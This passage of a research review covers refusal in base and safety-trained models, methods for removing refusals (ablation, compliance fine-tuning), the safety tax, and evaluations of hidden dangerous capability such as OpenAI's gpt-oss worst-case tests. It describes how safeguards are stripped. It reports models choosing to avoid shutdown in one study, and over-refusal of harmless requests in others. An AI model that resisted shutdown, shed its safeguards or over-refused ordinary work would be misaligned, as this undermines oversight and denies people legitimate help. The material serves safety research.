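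These results don't show that later training only reveals what a base model can already do. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B. They studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, and acknowledge that the longer training of commercial models may add abilities that no opening would bring out. Their tests covered mathematics and programming, not tool use.

### Harmful answers and useful answers

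Older base models gave harmful answers far more often than their chat versions. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the chat version. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the chat version. These rates don't measure the quality of the answers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured quality as well. They gave five base models 240 harmful questions, first plainly and then with a prompt designed to draw out fuller answers. They also fine-tuned the chat version of each model to comply. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. The averages were:

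| Model | Base, plain question | Base, designed prompt | Chat version, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

When asked plainly, every base model scored lower than the fine-tuned chat version, but with the designed prompt every one scored higher. The smallest Llama model's rating for depth, for example, rose from 2.01 to 3.93, and its rating for detail rose from 2.18 to 3.52. The weak answers to plain questions evidently came largely from how the models responded rather than from missing knowledge. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that a base model's difficulty with instructions is not a dependable safeguard.

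The ratings are less convincing as evidence that base models give better harmful answers than stripped ones. The fine-tuned chat models received only the plain question, so the comparison favours the base models. Replies that don't help can also raise a model's average rating. With another prompt, meant to make base models behave like assistants, Llama 2 70B scored 1.22 for relevance, which measures how well a reply did what the user asked. It still scored 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy, and its average of 3.29 was higher than with the plain question.

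Model size made almost no difference to the ratings either. With the designed prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter one, although the larger model knows much more. GPT-4 may have been rating presentation more than substance. All five models date from 2023, so none of the chat versions had the reasoning training that would now give a model stripped of its safeguards an advantage.

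### Base models that refuse

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests. However, they found that harmful requests already produced activations along the refusal direction in four base models, and they suggested that safety training repurposes this signal.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical opening phrases, so they may have missed some.

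One explanation is that pretraining data now includes text from chatbots. A base model trained on many conversations in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request is likely to continue a new dangerous request with a refusal. Some developers also add such text deliberately. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models.

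Chatbot text can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were statements that it did not understand or could not help. People often write that they can't help because they don't know how, so a base model could learn this kind of refusal from ordinary web pages. According to a comment on the post, Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of requests.

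Measurements from 2026 show that refusals are common in newer base models but vary enormously:

- *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to three base models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. The instruction-trained version of each refused more.
- Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo-3-7B refused 56.3% of unsafe requests and 5.5% of safe ones that resembled them.
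- *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in an OLMo base model given 60 harmful prompts, whereas all four versions from later stages of training refused nearly every one.

The two Olmo results may differ because the tests used different requests, prompt formats or model releases. Base models are very sensitive to such details. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed the first few tokens of Olmo-3-7B's reply in different ways, its refusal rate for unsafe requests ranged from 17.7% to 99.4%. A single refusal rate for a base model therefore depends on the test set-up as much as on the model.

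A model that doesn't refuse an unsafe request may still fail to help with it. An AI judge labelled Olmo-3-7B's responses harmful for 27.3% of unsafe requests, and about another 16% of responses were neither refusals nor harmful. The harmful label also covered replies that only repeated the request or had barely begun to comply, so the share of useful answers was probably below 27.3%.

Researchers who want to use a recent base model as an unsafeguarded baseline have to check it for refusals and may have to remove them. Kissane and colleagues used directional ablation, which almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but did not work on LLaMA 1.

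### Safety training during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models with 1.7 billion parameters safer by changing how they learned from web text. They rated the text for harmfulness, rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the risks, and turned the worst ones into moral lessons or conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also marked unsafe passages with a tag, so that software could later steer the model away from generating text likely to carry that tag.

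Because base models continue text, the researchers tested them by rewriting harmful requests as the beginnings of texts. The ordinary base model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After both models received instruction training that included refusals, almost no attacks succeeded on either.

The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmless mathematics problems. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time on the ordinary model and 8.4% on the safety-pretrained one. These headline figures measure how well safeguards survive harmless fine-tuning, not how raw base models behave.

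The researchers also added the changes one at a time and measured attack success after the same fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The tags account for most of the remaining fall to about 8%. They are partly meant to guide the software that generates the text, which someone running the model on their own computer could leave out. The protection may then be closer to the 20.0% in the table.

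Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack, perhaps because it never learned how to respond to harmful material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the same in base models, where the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation. The safest models were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and then on the rewritten passages and refusals as well.

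Training only on safe text also seems to have reduced the model's factual knowledge. It answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included the rewritten material from the start. Their average scores on seven ability tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%. But no model in the study solved more than 7.4% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems, so these tests could not show whether safety pretraining harms advanced reasoning.

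Over-refusal is another possible drawback. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests about controversial subjects. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes a competing method, gives examples of the model from Maini and colleagues refusing ordinary requests, including one for a piece about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare. The competing method reduced the share of a base model's continuations that were harmful from 9.89% to 1.01%. The 9.89% for the ordinary base model is far below the 44% that Maini and colleagues measured for theirs, another sign that unsafeguarded baselines differ widely.

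Pretraining text can affect whether a model acts in its own interests, as well as what it refuses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary data chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the data described AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. A large difference remained after both models received the same instruction and safety training, so a model can inherit tendencies from its base model that nobody taught it on purpose.

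The safety-pretraining results come from very small models and mostly from harmless fine-tuning. They don't show whether refusals learned in pretraining would survive someone deliberately training the model to comply, or whether removing them would reduce the model's abilities more than removing refusals learned later.

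## Whether removal improves performance on harmless tasks

Models stripped of their refusals clearly refuse fewer harmless questions, but there is little sign that they regain ability lost to safety training. Some people use these uncensored models for ordinary work because they believe that refusal training makes a model less able and that removing the refusals reverses the loss. Safety training can reduce ability, sometimes severely. But a stripped model that outscores its original has not necessarily recovered lost ability, since it may also score higher by chance or by answering harmless questions that the original refused.

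### Fewer refusals of harmless questions

Young used 350 harmless prompts to test for over-refusal, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Most of the prompts came from XSTest, a collection that includes safe questions with alarming wording. Over-refusal fell by a statistically significant amount in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was a failed edit of Gemma 4 31B, which had not reduced refusals of harmful requests either.

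The same models barely improved on tests of ability. The largest average gain over five tests was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance because it was the best of 42 results.

For people who work in medicine or computer security, a model's willingness to answer may matter more than its benchmark score. Ordinary benchmarks barely measure this willingness because they contain few questions that a model would refuse. If a benchmark does include such questions, removing a model's safeguards can raise its score even if its ability hasn't changed, because refusals count as wrong answers.

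A model may also hold information back in the answers it does give. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with their abliterated versions on harmless prompts that look sensitive, written in English and five other languages. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair. In most cases, it chose the abliterated version more often in the other languages than in English. Refusals explained most of this difference on the prompts that models are most likely to refuse by mistake, but little of it on the other prompts. When both versions answered, the judge's preference mostly reflected practical detail and breadth, followed by accuracy and clarity.

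These results are better evidence of a difference between languages than of an overall gain. Two equally good models would each win about half the comparisons, so a model without safeguards can win often without being better. An AI judge may also favour a more detailed answer even if the details are wrong.

### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning ability a model loses during safety training. Its main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. That training had raised the model's scores but also made it give many more harmful answers.

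Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. In the direct refusals, a short, fixed thought came before the refusal. In the safety-reasoning examples, the model thought through the request at length before responding. The last column below shows the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
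|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With direct refusals added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With safety reasoning added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on direct refusals cut its average score almost in half and left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training it on safety reasoning lowered the average by 7.1 points, a relative loss of 11%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means three more mistakes, which could be due to chance. The falls on the other two tests are less likely to be due to chance.

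Examples of direct refusals almost eliminated the model's harmful answers, while examples of safety reasoning only halved them. Greater safety did not consistently come with a greater loss of ability across models. Safety reasoning lowered the GPQA score of another model, LIMO32B, from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it any safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, lost 1 point on GPQA from safety reasoning and 15 from direct refusals.

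Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the training updated all of the model's weights, went through the examples five times and included no mathematics or science problems that might have preserved those skills. A model trained a thousand times on the same brief thought may learn to reason briefly about everything. Developers can avoid some of this trade-off. DeepSeek, for example, describes a late stage of R1's training that was meant to improve harmlessness and reasoning together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and ability together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

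### Safety examples in the model's own style

Most safety training examples come from people or other models. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that imitating this unfamiliar text causes the safety tax. They asked the model to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. When the model rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original example.

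They tried this with three sets of safety examples on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Its averages afterwards were:

| Safety examples | As supplied | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT, with a fixed three-step structure | 21.1% | 42.3% |
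| STAR-1, with longer reasoning about safety policies | 40.7% | 44.1% |

With direct refusals, restating the examples avoided about three-quarters of the loss. The model's MATH-500 score, for instance, fell from 81.4% to 65.6% with restating and to 10.2% without it. Responses were only slightly less safe, averaging 96.3% safe on three tests with restating and 99.5% without it. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the average performance score fell from 68.4% to 60.1% with restating and to 47.0% without it.

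In another experiment, Xie and colleagues used 600 examples throughout and raised the share restated by the model from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers became more like those it gave before safety training. This is good evidence that restating the examples helps, but it does not show that style is the reason. Restating a thousand copies of one fixed thought also makes them more varied and perhaps longer. The benefit was largest for the two sets with a rigid format and small for STAR-1, so repetition may have caused much of the loss in accuracy.

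One version of the training used restated direct refusals and a low-rank update, which changes the weights in fewer ways. Safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2%. This was a single run, but it shows that a model can learn to refuse without losing accuracy on these tests.

The experiments also show how easily over-refusal can develop. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest questions. After training on only ten direct refusals, it refused 48% of them. Those ten examples also raised its average rate of safe responses to 89.3%, which suggests that the model already had much of what it needed to refuse.

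Other researchers have reduced the safety tax by training the model on text it wrote itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs a model to be safe, has it write refusals, and trains it on the ones that pass a filter. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this removes only part of the tax, because the model still has to reproduce a fixed text from beginning to end. They found that instructing a small Qwen model to be safe changed the probabilities of the first ten tokens most and had much less effect after about the thirtieth. Training on a complete refusal therefore adjusts the weights for many tokens that have little to do with whether to refuse.

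An alternative to training on fixed examples lets the model write its own answer during training and compares each token with what a frozen copy of the model, instructed to be safe, would have written. The weights barely change where the two already agree. In five reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than fixed examples did, and the smaller models benefited most.

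Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, correct the training steps themselves. At each step, they calculate which change to the weights would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

> corrected safety change = safety change − the part that opposes the reasoning change

Suppose a model has two weights, reasoning improves in the direction (0, 1), and the safety change is (2, −1). Removing the −1 leaves (2, 0), which still improves safety but no longer works against reasoning. Sun and colleagues report that with this method, models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning ability. The mathematical guarantee that the change won't harm reasoning holds only approximately, for small steps. They also trained the models on reasoning problems during the safety training,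 which could have made up for some loss.

The success of these methods suggests that the performance loss comes mainly from how developers teach refusal, not from the ability to refuse. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) also supports this, reporting that uncensored models kept their general abilities after researchers added refusal with a small weight edit and no further training. The edit needed a safety instruction in the system prompt to work fully. But unfamiliar style does not explain the whole loss, because Xie and colleagues' models still fell 8 or 9 points below their original averages after full training on direct refusals, even with the examples restated.

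### Does removal give the ability back?

Whether a model can recover lost ability depends on how safety training changed it. If the training overwrote weights that the model needs for reasoning, directional ablation, which removes a refusal direction, won't restore them. If the model only learned to cut its thinking short, the ability may still be there, but ablation is poorly suited to recovering it. A habit of thinking briefly would affect harmful and harmless requests alike, so it would largely cancel out when the refusal direction is computed as the difference between the model's average activations on the two.

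Young's tests could not have shown much recovery of this kind, because the models ran with reasoning switched off. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested models that reason at length, and the ablated versions did worse than the originals in 10 of 12 comparisons.

A community comparison, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, also left reasoning on for its mathematics test, GSM8K. It covers 12 published variants of one model, ten abliterated and two fine-tuned, and has not been peer reviewed. Two of the 12 scored higher than the original on GSM8K and ten scored lower. The best scored 83.4%, compared with 82.0% for the original, a difference that chance could explain on a test with 1,319 problems. Abliterlitics describes this variant as reasoning more reliably than the original, but it scored 16.9 points lower on a test of recognising sarcasm.

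Abliterlitics also calculates accuracy on only the problems that a model finished. Five variants improved by that measure, but one of them failed to finish 19.6% of the problems, compared with 7.6% for the original model, and its overall score fell by 10.5 points. If a model tends to get stuck on harder problems, leaving those out makes its accuracy look better than it is.

Other comparisons show losses or mixed results. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tested common sense, knowledge and instruction-following. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning caused large losses on MMLU and IFEval, while weight editing caused comparatively small ones.

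*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested models as agents that look for weaknesses in software. The modified version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 2.0% of runs, compared with 5.3% for the original, although refusals can prevent success on such tasks and removing them should therefore help. An abliterated Llama 3.1 8B could not use the tools in the required format. The original and modified Gemma models also differed on ordinary coding tasks, so refusals of security work cannot be the only cause of the differences between them.

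A direct test would measure a model's reasoning, give it safety training that lowers its scores, remove the refusals and measure its reasoning again. Nikolić and colleagues came close to this when they trained Llama models to refuse mathematics questions and then trained them to answer again. Accuracy ended slightly below its original level. But after the refusal training the models refused nearly every question, so there is no measure of how much that training had reduced their ability or how much the second round restored it.

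*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested restoring refusals that harmless fine-tuning had weakened. Ten safety examples were enough to restore them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Restoring the refusals left the models' general ability largely intact, so removing them again could recover little performance.

Removing safeguards could still improve performance in a model whose safety training was as crude as repeating the same thought a thousand times, since such a model would have the most performance to regain. Someone might recover its reasoning by removing its refusals and also training it on worked problems, but any gain from the worked problems would be due to the new training.

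### Lower scores on TruthfulQA

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, tend to fall after safeguards are removed, even when scores on other tests hold steady. Arditi and colleagues found losses of up to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. In Abliterlitics' unreviewed comparison, all 12 variants scored lower than the original model's 62.2%, by between 1.6 and 17.2 points.

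Removing most refusals need not cause a large loss on this test. The most compliant variant answered 89.8% of harmful requests and lost 14.3 points, while the next most compliant answered 85.8% and lost only 4.6 points. The variant with the largest loss answered only 67.0% and was also badly damaged in other ways.

Safety training can also improve performance on some harmless tasks. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that raised the TruthfulQA scores of four small models by 9 to 14 points. Their scores on four other tests changed by between −3.7 and +3.0 points, with an average loss of about half a point. Removing the training later could therefore restore only a little ability on tests like these, and it might undo a large gain in truthfulness.

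The changes may reflect caution more than knowledge. The true answer to a TruthfulQA question is often that a supposed effect doesn't exist or that nobody knows. A model trained to be careful may favour such answers, and removing its safeguards may make it more likely to repeat the popular claim without any loss of knowledge. Fafuła's finding that edited models became more optimistic about share prices is consistent with this.

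## Whether safety training hides dangerous capability

A safety-trained model can fail a test of dangerous ability because it can't do the task or because it refuses to. If it refuses, the score is a poor measure of what a misuser could get from the model once the safeguards are gone. Harmless wording mostly avoids this problem, but it remains in tests made up of openly hazardous requests. One model that scored zero on such a test beat human experts after further training that included removing its refusals. Developers can look for hidden ability by testing a version that doesn't refuse, but how much they find also depends on whether the model ever learned the hazardous material.

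### How refusals lower a score

Refusals can hide what a model knows. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran into this problem when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a test about laboratory work with especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If refusals counted as failures, Opus 4 would have scored less than 10%, however much it knew. On the questions they did answer, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 were both more accurate than GPT-5.5.

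The obvious way to correct for refusals is to leave out the refused questions, but Opus 4's corrected score then rests on less than a tenth of the test, and those questions may be easier than the rest.

SecureBio's corrected figures exclude any run with a refusal, so they can also leave out help the model actually gave. In a protein design exercise, GPT-5.5 often declined the task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave an analysis that partly or fully solved the original task. In one part of the exercise, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero.

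Vague answers are harder to spot than refusals because a grader could easily mistake them for ignorance. SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which often gave high-level direction but left out practical detail. The models also refused so many questions in two of the biologists' specialist fields that the biologists had trouble establishing how much the models knew about them.

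### Harmless and hazardous wording

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, tested similar chemistry knowledge in two forms. They started with about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. Finally, they fine-tuned five Llama 3 models to comply with harmful requests, and compared each with its original:

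| Model | Refusals of open-ended requests | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74% → 8% | 22% → 23% | 15% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% → 3% | 28% → 29% | 18% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% | 15% → 23% |

Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, as in the Safety Gap study. The original models already answered these harmlessly worded questions, so removing their refusals could reveal little hidden knowledge.

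More surprisingly, the last column shows that only one model gave more correct answers to the open-ended requests, even though refusals fell sharply. Its gain of 8 points amounts to three questions. Bowen and colleagues put little weight on the open-ended scores, partly because the automatic judge was inconsistent. It scored the original Llama 3.2 3B as answering 18% of the requests correctly, although the model had answered only 16%. Still, the results suggest that models aren't always able to give good answers to the requests they refuse.

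Some evidence suggests that scores on harmless questions track knowledge that is more hazardous. WMDP's creators withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after training meant to erase such knowledge. But the withheld questions were also multiple-choice, so this result doesn't show whether either set predicts how well a model can carry out a task.

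For tasks, the wording and purpose of the request matter much more. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions of an OpenAI model released to a limited group in June 2026: the launch candidate, and a "railfree" version without trained refusals. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused outright. The railfree version set a new record, getting past one commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts. (The method was already known, and SecureBio considers it inconvenient to use in practice.)

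On knowledge tests, by contrast, the model's strength was clear even with its refusals in place. The launch candidate outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of the four tests. Its results alone would have shown that it had expert-level knowledge of biology, but not that it could defeat a screening system.

### The argument for testing both versions

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report two sets of results for every leading model. Tests without safeguards, which they call pre-mitigation, estimate how much harm someone could do after getting round or removing them. Tests with safeguards, or post-mitigation, show how well the safeguards work. The combination suggests what a developer can safely do with the model:

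| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to host or to publish the weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | May be safe to host, with secure weights and tight limits on fine-tuning | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

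They illustrated this with four hosted models, using WMDP chemistry questions to estimate ability and the 39 open-ended requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied as rarely as o1, but scored lower on chemistry, at about 55% and 45%.

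If 60% on the chemistry test were the limit of acceptable ability, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be safe to host, and the other two might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit were 80%, all four might be suitable for release. These conclusions depend heavily on a threshold that nobody has justified, and Bowen and colleagues don't present them as real safety assessments.

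Bowen and colleagues argue that testing both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals helps developers plan, even if a lack of dangerous abilities or reliable refusals would be enough to show that the current model is safe. A developer who relies on lack of ability will need working safeguards once a later model has that ability, and one who relies on refusals should know what would happen if they failed. The case for relying on refusals alone is also much weaker for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their refusals.

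Another objection is that building a helpful-only model creates a dangerous model that a thief or an insider could steal. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this risk.

Testing a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests, still gives only a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because better prompts or tools might raise its score. Developers often train a model to refuse and to reason at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals. They then have to make one with extra training, which can also change the model's abilities.

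### What developers disclose

Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published detailed results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for weapons-related abilities, but hadn't said how often that version refused. Google had published such results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Meta reported that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1 405B, but didn't make clear whether the version it tested had safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the safeguarded models.

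As of July 2025, at least two developers had tested helpful-only models, according to a table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Others had reported no tests or hadn't mentioned the subject. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

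Readers of these reports need to check which safeguards the testers removed. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran its evaluations "without system-level safeguards", a phrase that covers filters but not trained refusals. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task even though SecureBio had switched off OpenAI's biology filters, so removing filters alone would not have shown what the model could do.

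### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough public test of this kind is the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and train an existing model further, but could not build one as good from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do, training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, further with OpenAI's own methods.

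Wallace and colleagues made three modified versions. They trained one with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0%, and they report that it could do so while maintaining scores on tests such as GPQA. For the biology version, they combined this kind of training with training on web browsing, expert biology data and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking challenges from competitions, with access to a terminal and a web browser.

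| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Long-form questions on biological threats | Professional-level hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|
| As released | About 0%, because it refused | Did not refuse |
| Trained to comply | Refusals of unsafe requests near 0% | No refusals to remove |
| Trained for biology | Above the human experts' score of about 20% | – |
| Trained for cybersecurity | – | 3 points below o3, with no clear gain over the released model |

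OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the versions of gpt-oss without refusals could provide relevant information on all five stages of creating a biological threat that the long-form questions cover. The released model's score of zero on those questions would therefore have misled a reader who took it as evidence that gpt-oss had no knowledge of the subject.

The biology version did less well at practical troubleshooting. On a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored below the median expert's score of 42%. On a new test built from protocols that aren't available online, it scored below 36.4%, the threshold for the top fifth of experts. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, it beat the equivalent threshold of 63%, but not the 80% reached by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

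Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with a helpful-only version of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. The biology version scored one point higher on the multiple-choice test and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, which uses the final release instead of a slightly earlier version, o3 is ahead on all of these tests. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the biology version averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. After a broader assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio still judged the biology version less reliable than o3.

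The biology version was generally the strongest open-weight model, but another model was close on most tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, without substantially advancing them.

That comparison was uneven, mostly in ways that would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The researchers hadn't given the other open models the same extra training, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. They also had to jailbreak those models to get answers to the long-form questions, which may have made the answers worse.

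Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability even if each one is only slightly better than the last. Their comparison with o3 was reasonable in August 2025, but SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that hosted models have advanced considerably since then.

OpenAI had its methods reviewed before publication by SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

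### Ability revealed and ability added

The gain from the released model to the biology version mixes two things that are worth separating:

> ability revealed = score with refusals removed − score as released

> ability added = score after further training − score with refusals removed

Suppose a model scores 0% as released, 30% once it stops refusing and 36% after training in the subject. Removing refusals revealed 30 points, and the training added 6. Comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that all 36 points require expert data and a large budget, when anyone who can remove the refusals can get 30 of them.

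The calculation works only if every version has the same tools. If only the last version can search the web, the calculation includes the search tool's contribution in the effect of the training.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. Training in the subject evidently mattered less. An attacker with far fewer resources than the one they imagined could therefore have achieved much of the same improvement, at least on tests where the released model refused.

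In cybersecurity, by contrast, refusals were not hiding any ability, because the released model never refused the hacking tests. Any gain from further training therefore had to come from new skill, and there was hardly any. The trained version's improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. It had web access but did not use it in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Other approaches, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most 4 points. No version could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

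Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so brief training in hacking had little left to improve. Retrying helps slowly, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code for vulnerabilities, but less so for an intruder who has to avoid notice.

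Their attempt may still have fallen short of the worst case. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

### Knowledge the model never learned

If a developer keeps hazardous material out of pretraining, removing the refusals should reveal less. OpenAI did this only partly for gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous biology and roughly halving the text from several other biology sources. To see whether the halving had any effect, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI hadn't reduced. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so the remaining text was evidently enough for gpt-oss to learn the subject.

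O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about hazardous biology. Their strongest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version used a second program in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

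O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because a model can get 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest option, without knowing any biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the options are not presented side by side, and measured the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general tests showed no noticeable loss.

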